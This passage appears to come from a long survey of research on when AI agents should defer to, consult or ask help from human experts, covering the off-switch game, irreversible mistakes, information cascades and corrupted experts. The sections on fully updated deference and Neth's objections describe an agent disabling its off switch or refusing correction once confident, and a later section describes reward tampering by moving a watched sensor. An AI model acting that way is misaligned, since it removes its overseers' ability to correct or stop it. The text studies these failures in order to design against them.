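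The researchers prove that an agent who updates on the orders by Bayes' rule, and then takes the action that looks best, does at least as well on average as one who always obeys, and better if the expert ever errs. The simulations used a simpler agent, who adopts the weights that make the past orders most probable. She also did better than an agent who always obeys, and she obeyed less as she learned, until she followed only the orders that really were best. With a worse expert, she eventually gained more but took longer to get there.

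These results assume that the agent knows which features matter. When the researchers hid some of them from her, she disobeyed more than she should have and could do worse than an agent who always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, she obeyed more than necessary but still did better than always obeying. An agent who is unsure what the expert cares about is therefore better off considering too many possibilities than too few.

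Missing features can cause disobedience by making a sensible order look like a mistake. Suppose the engineer thinks that the specialist cares only about output and power use, which rise together with the speed of the line. If he cares more about raising output, she should run the line as fast as possible, and if he cares more about saving power, as slowly as possible. No weighting of the two makes a medium speed best, so if he orders a medium speed because of the noise, she will treat the order as a mistake.

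Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The agent obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each order separately, whether any weights in its model would explain that order. Unless the model can explain nearly all ten, it is probably missing something, and the agent should keep obeying. In the simulations, this agent did better than one without the test when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

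### When the agent has nothing left to learn

If an agent defers only because the expert knows something she doesn't, she may stop deferring once she has learned it. Critics of the uncertainty approach call this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an agent could build any of three production lines and doesn't know which one the expert wants. The right line would be worth 100 if she built it, and the other two would be worth nothing. The expert knows which one he wants but is a worse builder, so his version would be worth 60. Her expected value is about 33 if she guesses and 60 if she lets him build. If she can learn what he wants by watching him, which reduces the value by 10, and then build the line herself, her expected value is 90.

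Her uncertainty therefore gives her a reason to study the expert, but not necessarily to stay under his control. If she expects to know better later, she has a reason to prevent him from stopping her now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, in which the expert's decision is the agent's only source of information. With other sources, she might disable the switch, learn what she needs and then decide for herself.

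Defenders of the approach reply that an agent who has learned what the expert wants should go ahead, because he then gets 90 instead of 60. That is right if the line he wants is one of the three. If he wants a fourth that she never considered, she will confidently build something worthless and see his objections as errors, much like the order for a medium speed. Defenders say that giving the agent a wide enough range of possibilities at the start is a separate problem. Critics answer that people wanted a deferential agent because they doubted they could provide that range.

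Making the agent believe that she can't learn the expert's aims would not help, because she would then have no reason to treat his stopping her as evidence about them. The criticism seems too strong as a general argument against deferring out of uncertainty, because an agent may be far from having learned everything. But it does show that the protection is weakest when the agent is confident and wrong.

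#### Neth's objections

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an agent may refuse to defer even before it has learned everything, partly because it may not want the information. The off-switch result relies on the same kind of reasoning as Good's theorem, so it fails for the same kinds of agent, such as those that doubt their own updating. Neth adds that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should expect to make mistakes in updating sometimes.

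His other objection concerns misleading answers. Rob, a software assistant, is considering a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected payoff of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her and obeying raises the expected payoff to 40.5. But if she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. The formula above gives the same figure, with G = 40.5 and L = 0.5.

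At an error rate of 2%, obeying her is worth about 39.7. If Rob could hear her answer and still choose freely, the expected payoff would be 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. An agent can therefore value information, as Good's theorem requires, and still refuse to commit to obeying it.

Neth considers several replies:

- *An error rate above 1% is too pessimistic.* However small the rate is, some agent will be confident enough to ignore the expert.
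- *Designers could make the agent assume that people never mislead.* Such an agent would be bad at any task that depends on understanding people, and a false model of them can itself cause failures of deference.
- *Refusals would be rare.* A single one could do permanent damage, and misleading answers are common enough that nobody should assume refusals will be rare.
- *An agent should not defer to someone who is probably wrong.* Neth accepts this if the agent's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to get those beliefs right.

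The last exchange matters most because it distinguishes the agent's view from that of whoever has to rely on her. Take an agent with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.25, and an expert who errs 10% of the time. By her estimate, a rule requiring her always to propose would reduce the value of each act by 0.05. Now suppose her employer thinks the true mean may be −0.5. If it is, acting loses 0.50 and proposing loses only 0.05. The employer should impose the rule if the chance of this is above about 10%, even though the agent sees no benefit in it.

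One way to impose such a rule on an AI system is to make obedience itself an aim. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes objectives that include obeying commands, and argues that an agent with these objectives has an incentive to wait for the human, regardless of what each side knows or how often the human errs. The paper also shows that accepting correction and producing good results are logically independent, so an agent may still do harm by obeying a mistaken order.

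### When to ask

The off-switch game has only one decision. In a longer job, the value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Suppose the engineer has to ship one machine on Monday and another on Tuesday. They shared an oil supply that may have been contaminated, so their bearings are either both failing or both sound. For each machine, the payoffs and her credence in a fault match those in the original repair case. She replaces the bearings as sealed units, so she learns nothing about one machine by repairing the other.

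On Monday the specialist's reliability is 0.8, which makes his advice worth 17 per machine. By Tuesday he will have a laboratory report that raises his reliability to 0.9 and the value of his advice to 23.5 per machine. He charges 20 for a call, and she will call him at most once.

| When she calls | Value for first machine | Value for second machine | Total after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 17 | 17 | 14 |
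| Tuesday, after shipping the first machine | 0 | 23.5 | 3.5 |
| Tuesday, having held the first machine back | 23.5 | 23.5 | 27, less the cost of delay |

If the engineer were deciding only about the first machine, calling on Monday would lose her 3. The call is worth making because she can also use the answer for Tuesday's decision. Waiting for the better answer is worthwhile only if holding back the first machine loses her less than 13. If she ships it on Monday and calls on Tuesday, she gets better advice but can use it only once.

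*When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about choices in which some options expire before the next piece of information arrives and others stay open. Suppose the agent would gain at least as much by choosing among the lasting options after the information arrives as the most she could lose by delaying any one of them. Then she need only consider the options about to expire. Waiting counts as one of these, so she should not take another option just because it is expiring.

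The researchers tested the idea on a simulated firm that orders stock. A cheap supplier closes before an updated forecast arrives, while an expensive one stays open and keeps its price unchanged. The firm should therefore wait for the forecast before ordering from the expensive supplier, and a learning system restricted to doing so earned more than an unrestricted one. When the researchers added a surcharge for late orders from that supplier, ordering early became worthwhile in some situations once the surcharge passed about 0.54 per unit.

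#### How quickly an answer loses its value

Once the agent has started work, her earlier steps may depend on the fact she failed to ask about. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, put a simple limit on what an answer can still be worth:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of steps so far that depend on the missing fact)

If three-quarters of the engineer's work so far assumed the wrong kind of bearing, the right answer is worth at most a quarter of what it was worth at the start. It may be worth less, because she also has to undo that work.

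The researchers measured the decline by removing a piece of information from the AI systems' instructions and supplying it at fixed points in the work. The table shows results for tasks that involved using software tools, as the number of percentage points that receiving the information added to the chance of at least one success in three attempts, compared with never receiving it.

| When the answer arrived | Missing fact: the goal | Missing fact: which data to use |
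|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | +40 | +24 |
| 10% of the way through | +38 | +13 |
| 30% | +10 | +3 |
| 50% | +4 | +3 |
| 70% | −1 | −1 |
| 90% | −1 | −8 |

Answers about the goal kept nearly all their value when given 10% of the way through, but lost most of it by 30%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about data stay useful until about halfway, but on these figures they too had lost most of their value by 30%. The groups were small, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Some late answers still helped. On code-repair tasks, telling the system about a missing rule 90% of the way through raised the success rate from 56% to 68%.

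The systems did not ask early enough when left to themselves. Over 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, on average 43% of the way through; Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through; and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently. Asking immediately isn't always right, since an agent may use a question on something it would soon have found out anyway.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, treat the choice of when to ask for help as a stopping problem. Waiting may show the agent whether it needs help, but it may also wait until help would no longer work. They also explain why the chance of failure alone is a poor guide. Suppose two jobs are each 60% likely to fail. If a quick question could still save one but nothing could save the other, the agent should ask only about the first.

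### What other people learn from a deferring agent

When someone defers in public, others may treat the borrowed opinion as new evidence. Suppose several specialists judge the same machine in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Half of such machines are failing, and each specialist's own evidence is correct two times in three. If the earlier verdicts and a specialist's own evidence balance exactly, he follows his own.

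1. The first specialist reports what his own evidence suggests.
2. The second does the same, because if he disagrees with the first, the evidence is balanced.
3. If the first two agree, the third should side with them whatever his own evidence suggests. Two signals against his one make it 2 to 1 that they are right.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have said the same thing in any case, so he learns nothing from the third verdict. He is in the same position as the third specialist and also follows, and so does everyone after him.

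Economists call this an information cascade. The first two specialists are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. They disagree with probability 4/9, in which case their verdicts cancel out and the next two start afresh. One cascade in five therefore settles on the wrong answer. There is a 91% chance that a cascade has begun by the time six specialists have spoken.

If ten specialists in a row say "failing", an engineer who thinks they judged independently will put the odds at 1,024 to 1. The verdicts support odds of only 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8, because the last eight specialists followed the others and their verdicts add no information. Each of those eight acted sensibly, since following the others improved his own chance of being right, but doing so also hid his evidence from everyone who came later.

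#### Reporting two opinions

The specialists can avoid this by each reporting two opinions. The essay *Tools for deferring gracefully* advises anyone who adjusts a probability in light of other people's views to share the unadjusted probability as well. The third specialist could say that his own readings suggest the bearing is sound, but that he would repair the machine because two colleagues think it is failing. He still gets the benefit of deferring, and the fourth specialist can count three pieces of evidence instead of two.

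If 21 specialists report their own evidence in this way, the majority will be wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a cascade. With 101 specialists, it will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Even among hundreds of borrowed opinions, 21 independent reports would bring the error down to 6%, provided listeners can tell which are which. The essay also recommends naming the source of a borrowed opinion, so that someone who hears it from two people does not count it twice.

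Separate reports help only if the specialists form their own views before they hear anyone else's and report them honestly. Even then, separate reports can't remove a mistake that all the specialists make without influencing each other, such as trusting the same faulty gauge.

#### Rewards for seeming expert

*Dangers of deference*, an earlier essay, argues that widespread deference also changes who becomes an expert. If people give money and influence to whoever others regard as an expert, they create opportunities for hype and fraud. The problem grows when people choose whom to follow based on how many followers someone already has.

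Suppose a specialist can earn 100 by attracting clients. Becoming good at the job would cost him 30, while learning only to look good would cost 10 but would fool only clients who don't check his work. If a share q of clients check, he nets 100(1 − q) − 10 by looking good and 70 by being good, so looking good pays better when fewer than 20% of clients check. Each client who stops checking and follows the crowd makes faking expertise a little more profitable, and part of the harm falls on other clients.

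The essay argues for this effect but does not measure it. Following a shared reputation can also work well. In Douven and Kriegeskorte's simulation, agents found the best informants faster when they pooled their experience, but each agent learned the truth after every question. Where people seldom learn the truth, a reputation may reflect little more than earlier deference. The essay adds that people who only borrow opinions have less incentive to gather information themselves, and if they don't know the reasons behind an opinion, they can't tell how new evidence should change it.

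## Deciding when to ask if a mistake cannot be undone

The engineer could try things and see what happens instead of relying on other people's opinions. Most learning algorithms work this way, and the method is sound as long as she can recover from her mistakes, but a single permanent mistake can make it fail completely.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose she has to start an imported machine with two unlabelled switches. One starts the machine, which then earns 1 an hour forever. The other burns it out, so it never earns anything. She has no manual and no reason to prefer either switch. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

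Whichever switch she presses, she has a 50% chance of being wrong. Compared with someone who knew the right switch, she can expect to lose 5,000 over 10,000 hours and 500,000 over a million hours. Her expected regret per hour stays at 0.5 however long the machine runs, because she finds out which switch was right too late to use the knowledge.

Random experiments also become dangerous if she has many chances to run them. If she tries an unfamiliar act in 1% of hours, and one unfamiliar act in ten is ruinous, she has a 63% chance of ruin within 1,000 hours. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guaranteed results in general environments typically fall into every trap they encounter.

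Most of the theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some researchers assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, or that someone resets the environment after each attempt. Others measure regret only from the agent's present situation. By that standard, an engineer who has burned out the machine is doing as well as possible, because nothing she does now makes a difference.

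Without such assumptions, she needs prior knowledge or help. A manual or one question to a specialist who knows the switches would be enough. The problem is harder when she faces thousands of decisions and can't ask about them all, because she must then decide when to ask.

### Delegating until the expert's behaviour settles the question

Kosoy solves a version of this problem by letting an expert sometimes act in the agent's place. The expert doesn't have to be very good, but he has to meet two conditions:

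- He never enters a trap, which means that he never takes an act that permanently lowers what the agent can earn.
- In every situation, he has more than some small probability, ε, of taking an act that is best in the long run.

The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses and gives them equal credence. Each one describes both how the environment works and how the expert behaves.
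2. At the start of each block of steps, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credences, and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each act, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the expert would never take that act in this situation. If so, it delegates the step to him. Otherwise it acts.
4. It updates its credences on what happened, including what the expert did, and drops any hypothesis whose credence has fallen below a threshold, η.

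The third step protects the agent as long as the true hypothesis is on the list, because any act that passes the check is one that might really be taken by the expert, who never enters traps.

Suppose a machine can run slowly, which earns 0.5 an hour, or fast. Under the first hypothesis, running fast is safe and earns 1, and the specialist does it 10% of the time. Under the second, running fast wrecks the machine, and the specialist never does it. If the agent picks the second hypothesis, it plans to run the machine slowly, and it goes ahead alone because the specialist might do the same under either hypothesis. If it picks the first, it plans to run the machine fast, but it delegates because the specialist would never do that under the second.

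If the specialist runs the machine fast even once, this refutes the second hypothesis. The agent then runs it fast on its own and earns 1 an hour, while the specialist averages 0.55. If he keeps running it slowly, the agent gradually loses confidence in the first hypothesis, that running fast is safe. With a threshold of 0.01, it drops that hypothesis after 44 delegations. If running fast is in fact safe, the agent has about a 1% chance of wrongly dropping the hypothesis.

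The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about the expert, so it can expect to learn something each time. Kosoy shows that each delegation yields information at least proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty about N hypotheses is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most roughly ln N / (ηε).

#### How fast regret and delegations grow

The agent's horizon, H, is roughly the number of future steps it takes into account. Formally, H is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. Kosoy proves that regret against the best possible policy grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of delegations roughly in proportion to H^(1/4). The table ignores constants and assumes that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.

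| Horizon in steps | Regret | Regret per step | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Ignoring constants, the agent would delegate 100 times over 100 million steps and lose 1% of what it could have earned. But the constants are large. With only ten hypotheses, five possible acts and an ε of 0.1, the formula multiplies regret by at least 77, before a further constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The guarantee at 100 million steps then allows the agent to lose 77% of everything at stake. The bound on delegations rises from 100 to about 45,000, which is still only one step in 2,200. The result therefore shows that such learning is possible, but it does not guarantee good performance over any realistic period.

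An agent that always delegated would have no such guarantee. If every action is safe, an expert who chooses at random meets both conditions, and an agent that always delegated to that expert would never improve.

The word "never" is the weak point in the first condition. If a specialist wrecks one machine in 10,000, he has some chance of taking the ruinous act, so that act could pass the agent's check and the agent might then choose it deliberately.

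### Carrying knowledge over to similar situations

Kosoy's agent faces a finite number of situations, but no two machines vibrate in exactly the same way. In the earlier paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues allow endless new situations and don't give the agent a list of hypotheses about the environment. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the expert what he would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and regret is again the expert's chance of surviving every step minus the agent's.

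This standard is demanding because the total risk has to shrink as the number of steps grows. If the extra risk per step over T steps were 1/√T, an agent running for a million steps would face an extra risk of 0.1% at each step. It would be learning well by the usual standard of average regret, but it could expect 1,000 catastrophes if it were able to continue after each one.

The agent can't learn from the payoffs, since it never sees them. People observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. All the agent's information comes from the expert's answers, and it needs some way to apply them to new cases. The researchers therefore assume "local generalization": what the expert does in one situation is nearly as safe as his own choice in a similar one. If x and x′ are two situations, then

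|safety in x of the expert's act for x − safety in x of his act for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a fixed number that the agent need not know.

#### Why similarity is not enough

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the expert would have avoided.

Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two acts is perfectly safe. The other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that knows which act is safe in one section can't infer which is safe in any other.

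Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it will choose the wrong act about 450,000 times. A wrong act has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of being fatal, so the agent has about a 1 in 75,000 chance of surviving. An expert who knows the safe acts is certain to survive. The agent's chance is this low even though no single act is very dangerous and similar situations nearly always call for the same act.

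#### What makes the guarantee possible

The example depends on an expert whose behaviour has no overall pattern. The positive result also assumes that his policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. For instance, the engineer may know that the specialist stops the line whenever vibration exceeds some level, but not what that level is. This class qualifies if the vibration readings are spread out enough that they don't keep falling very close to that level.

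The algorithm runs a version of Hedge, the weighting method described earlier, over the policies the expert might have, and updates the weights using his answers to questions the agent asks at random. This limits how often the agent chooses a different act from the expert's. Before acting, the agent also checks whether it has seen the expert take the proposed act in a sufficiently similar situation. If it hasn't, it asks him, which limits how much damage a wrong choice can do.

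Suppose L is 0.001 and the agent asks unless a matching case lies within a distance of 0.1. Each wrong choice then adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so 200 wrong choices add at most 0.02. As the number of steps grows, the agent can require closer matches, and its total extra risk and its rate of asking both fall towards zero.

#### When acts change what comes next

The engineer has to keep the factory earning as well as survive. The first paper left open whether an agent could earn nearly as much as the expert in a world with irreversible moves and no resets, while asking the expert for help less and less often. The 2026 paper proves that it can, using essentially the same approach, even if there are infinitely many situations. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's reward with the expert's in separate runs from the same start. By this measure, an agent in Hell loses nearly everything if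 the expert would have gone to Heaven.

They split the agent's loss into two parts. One comes from taking worse acts than the expert would take in the situations the agent actually meets. The other comes from being in worse situations than he would have reached. The second part looks alarming, because one wrong turn could cost the agent all its remaining reward. But if the agent can limit the total extra risk of any irreversible event, it also limits the chance of such wrong turns. The result is

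lost reward over T steps ≤ (T + 1) × total extra risk

where each step earns at most 1. If the total extra risk over 100 million steps is 0.01, the agent loses at most about a million, or 1% of the most it could earn.

#### The price of more dimensions

These guarantees weaken quickly as situations vary in more ways. If the engineer needs an example within 0.1 of every point on a scale from 0 to 1, a few examples are enough, but covering every combination of values on ten independent scales to the same distance takes billions.

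Let n be the number of dimensions. In the earlier paper, the extra chance of catastrophe falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In the later paper, the number of questions and the lost reward both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows these rates at 100 million steps, without constants or logarithms. The last column gives the number of steps at which the later paper's rate of asking would fall to 1%.

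| Dimensions | Extra chance of catastrophe | Steps with a question, earlier paper | Steps with a question, later paper | Steps needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 5% | 1% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 16% | 5% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 19% | 43% | 22% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 43% | 10^44 |

An engineer who watched ten independent gauges would still ask about nearly half her decisions after making 100 million. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting the agent with a stock of the expert's past decisions, so that its questions would not have to cover the whole space. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it must compute a large set of candidate policies.

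### Assuming the worst

An agent can also avoid traps by being pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that assigns credences to a possibly infinite list of world models. It takes the most probable models until their combined credence exceeds a chosen level, β. It then judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and follows the plan whose worst result is best.

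Suppose the engineer is considering a new lubricant. With the old one, the long-run value of the machine is 0.6 for certain.

| Model | Her credence | Value with new lubricant |
|---|---|---|
| Works well | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Works slightly better | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Destroys the machine | 0.02 | 0 |

The expected value with the new lubricant is 0.77, so an ordinary agent would switch. With β at 0.95, she considers only the first two models, and their worst case of 0.65 is still high enough for her to switch. With β at 0.99, she also considers the third model, so she keeps the old lubricant.

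A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so this one learns by watching an expert. At each step, it samples one model of the world and one model of the expert from its credences, and works out how well that expert would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the expert, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given kind of event, even if nobody has described that event to it.

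The proof imagines a copy of the true model in which all reward stops for good once the event occurs. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the gloomy copy into account. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

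1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is its initial credence in the true model and c is the gloomy copy's credence as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Letting the expert act for a while at the start would help, because it would raise the agent's credence in the true model.

The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unfamiliar disaster may also avoid making an unprecedented improvement unless the expert makes it first. But the agent doesn't have to copy the expert exactly. In one example, an expert flips a fair coin to choose between an act with a reward of 1 and an act with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better act more than half the time.

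### What each guarantee requires

All three approaches make asking rare in the long run, but they assume different things.

| Approach | What the agent must have at the start | What the expert must be like | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A finite list that includes the truth about the world and the expert | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | The best possible policy |
| Plaut and colleagues | A class that includes the expert's policy, and a good measure of similarity | No minimum standard | The expert's own results |
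| Cohen and Hutter | A possibly infinite list that includes the truth about the world and the expert | No minimum standard for the performance result | The expert's own results, eventually |

Kosoy's guarantee is stronger than Plaut's because it requires the expert to meet a higher standard. Kosoy's agent can learn which of the expert's safe actions is best and then always take it, while Plaut's agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as the expert, mistakes included. Kosoy's result is more useful when the expert is cautious but mediocre, but if the expert occasionally wrecks a machine, only a weaker guarantee like Plaut's is available.

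None of these models includes a delay between asking and receiving an answer, during which a bearing could fail. They also assume that the expert's answers are his own, which may be false if someone has corrupted him or the channel.

### When nobody is available to ask

When doing nothing is safe, an agent can do that instead of asking an expert. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can abstain, for a payoff of 0, or commit to a policy it has already learned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that committing has a positive payoff in one familiar situation, and that the payoff changes only gradually with distance from that situation.

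An agent that always commits on its first step, however strange the situation, can provably have an infinite expected loss. Caution also has a limit. If every situation is extremely unfamiliar, committing might always earn 1 or might be disastrous, and the agent can't safely find out which because it learns nothing by abstaining.

Their algorithm sets a trusted distance from the familiar situation and always abstains beyond it. Within that distance, it divides situations into small cells and keeps committing in each cell until the evidence shows that doing so causes harm. It can therefore learn from mistakes that are bad but recoverable. The trusted distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the agent takes larger risks when it has more time to make up for its mistakes.

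The average regret per step eventually falls to zero for any fixed distribution of situations. The bound on regret again weakens as the number of dimensions grows, and its logarithmic factors weaken it further. With one dimension and 100 million steps, the bound's main term is 0.2% of the steps without the logarithmic factors and 73% with them. The method also does not protect against a trap that no later success could offset, because in this model every error can be offset over a long enough period.

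### Can an agent recognise an unfamiliar situation?

To ask at the right time, an agent has to notice that something has changed. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. They built on *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used levels where the coin was always at the right end during training but was placed randomly during testing. Agents trained this way often run past the coin to the end of the level, because they have learned to go right, which worked as well as seeking the coin during training.

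Trinh and colleagues let such an agent ask for help from a second agent, which they had trained on levels where the coin had been moved. When asked, this expert chose the next action. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels, and the score for a level was 10 if the character reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared methods at the same rate of asking for help.

Five methods made the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. All five did better than no help, even when the agent asked rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was what had changed.

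Two other methods used an anomaly detector, which measures how far an observation lies from those seen in training. One applied it to the screen image and did only slightly better than the first five methods. The other applied it to the agent's internal representation of the scene and did clearly better. But asking at random did about as well as the detectors and significantly better than the five methods based on uncertainty. The researchers suspect that random asking worked because it called the expert earlier in the level.

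To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two more systems on the test levels themselves, which would not normally be possible. Each learned when to use the original agent's action and when to use the expert's. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert alone.

| What the system could see | Asked when coin was on screen | Asked when coin was absent |
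|---|---|---|
| The screen image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The original agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The system that saw the image asked about the coin. The other asked near ledges, where the agent often needed help with its jumps. It seemed to ignore where the coin was, probably because the original agent's internal representation does not include the coin. The coin's position had never mattered separately in training, so tracking it would not have helped the agent.

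This is only one game, and missing a coin is a mild irreversible mistake. A larger follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods in 19 environments and trained more than 2,600 policies for deciding who should act. It also found no reliable method, since none was consistently best and a large gap remained between these policies and the best possible ones.

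Danesh and colleagues also found a way to simulate asking for help before any expert is available. They train a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks and use the fully trained agent as its expert. They then choose the policy for asking that works best for this pair. This selection method worked well enough that the researchers attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of the policies they tried.

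### Must the agent already know too much?

An obvious objection to the theoretical results is that they assume the hardest part of the problem is already solved. Kosoy's agent needs the true hypothesis on its list, and Plaut's needs a measure of similarity that reflects what matters. Either would already take an agent much of the way to knowing what is dangerous.

Heaven or Hell has no solution without some such assumption. Kosoy argues that assuming prior knowledge is not a strong assumption for tasks people can already do, since people have the knowledge and the challenge is to transfer it to the machine. Cohen and Hutter can make their list broad enough to include every computable model of the world, so it is hard to deny that the true model is on it, but no real agent could do the calculations. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian methods for this reason. Their agent only has to measure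 how far a new situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about. It doesn't need to know L or understand why the situations are alike.

That is a smaller demand, but the CoinRun results suggest it is still difficult to meet. Suppose running a machine fast is safe on dry days and ruinous on damp ones, and the specialist runs it fast only when it is dry. If none of the hypotheses on Kosoy's list includes humidity, they may all imply that the specialist would sometimes run it fast, in which case the agent does so on a damp day without asking. If Plaut's measure of similarity leaves out humidity, a damp day looks just like a dry one, and that agent, like Kosoy's, doesn't ask because it detects nothing unfamiliar.

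An agent that asks about 10% of its decisions, chosen at random, has a 90% chance of facing its first damp day without help. Random questions can reveal a recurring pattern if the agent runs long enough to see it, but they offer little protection when the first mistake cannot be undone. The specialist could watch and step in, but Cohen and Hutter warn that he may not recognise a dangerous sequence of acts, even one he would never have carried out himself.

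The designer could instead include every feature that might matter. This is safer, but each extra feature makes more situations look new. At the 2026 paper's rates for 100 million steps, an agent with a single vibration gauge asks a question on 1% of steps. Adding humidity raises this to about 5%, and adding eight more features raises it to 43%. If a mistake would be irreversible, the extra questions may well be worth asking, provided the specialist has time to answer them.

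## Allowing for an expert who may be corrupted

Asking more questions protects the engineer only as long as her specialist is reliable. The specialist may be reliable for years and then become unreliable without any change she can see.

### Error, bias and corruption

An expert who errs is still trying to answer the question. A biased expert wants a different decision than the agent does, but an agent who knows the expert's aims can allow for them. A corrupted expert's answers no longer track what they should, so his past record may be little help in predicting his next answer.

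Kosoy's essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists three ways a human operator can be corrupted. Someone may sabotage the channel, so that the specialist says "failing" and the engineer receives "sound". Someone may manipulate the specialist, for example by feeding him false readings. Or someone may replace him, so that a stranger answers his phone.

The agent's own acts can also corrupt the expert. Suppose a control system earns a point whenever the specialist approves of how it runs a machine. It can earn points either by running the machine well or by moving the sensor he watches to a quieter spot. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when a learning system has an incentive to tamper with its own reward, and describes design principles that remove it.

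*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) tests a remedy of this kind, in which the system asks for feedback on an act drawn separately from the one it takes. Suppose moving the sensor makes the specialist approve of everything. If the system asks him about the act it has taken, moving the sensor always wins approval. If it asks about a separately drawn act, the false approval goes to whichever act was drawn, so the system has no particular reason to move the sensor. The remedy does not address corruption by other people.

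### Why a high average is not enough

Suppose an agent acts on an expert's answers to 100 questions. She gains 1 from each of the 99 right answers and loses 150 from the one wrong answer. The expert is 99% reliable, but she ends up 51 worse off than if she had done nothing.

Suppose also that she would have lost only 1 from a mistake on any of the other 99 questions. If his single error had fallen at random, it would have had a 1 in 100 chance of falling on the high-stakes question, and her expected gain would have been 96.5. But whoever controls a corrupted expert can choose which questions he gets wrong. The table compares some precautions, assuming that checks are free, always correct and finished before she acts.

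| Precaution | Expected total if the error is random | Expected total if someone chooses the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | −51 |
| Take no action on the expensive question | 97.0 | 97 |
| Check ten answers at random | 96.9 | −35.9 |
| Check the ten answers with the most at stake | 98.2 | 98 |
| Act only if an independent expert, also right 99% of the time, agrees | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| Act only if an expert with the same corrupted source agrees | 96.5 | −51 |

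Avoiding the high-stakes question caps the harm from each answer but not the number of harmful answers. An expert who was wrong on all 99 low-stakes questions would cause her a total loss of 99, so she also needs a limit on total losses. A cap on stakes also fails if small decisions add up to a large one, as when ten minor adjustments together wreck a machine. And if the expert is sound, the cap deprives her of help where it would be most useful.

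A second opinion helps only if the same corruption has not reached both experts. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, considers a case where one compromised model provider serves all the systems meant to check one another's work. The correlation between the systems' errors then approaches 1, and the extra checkers stop improving detection.

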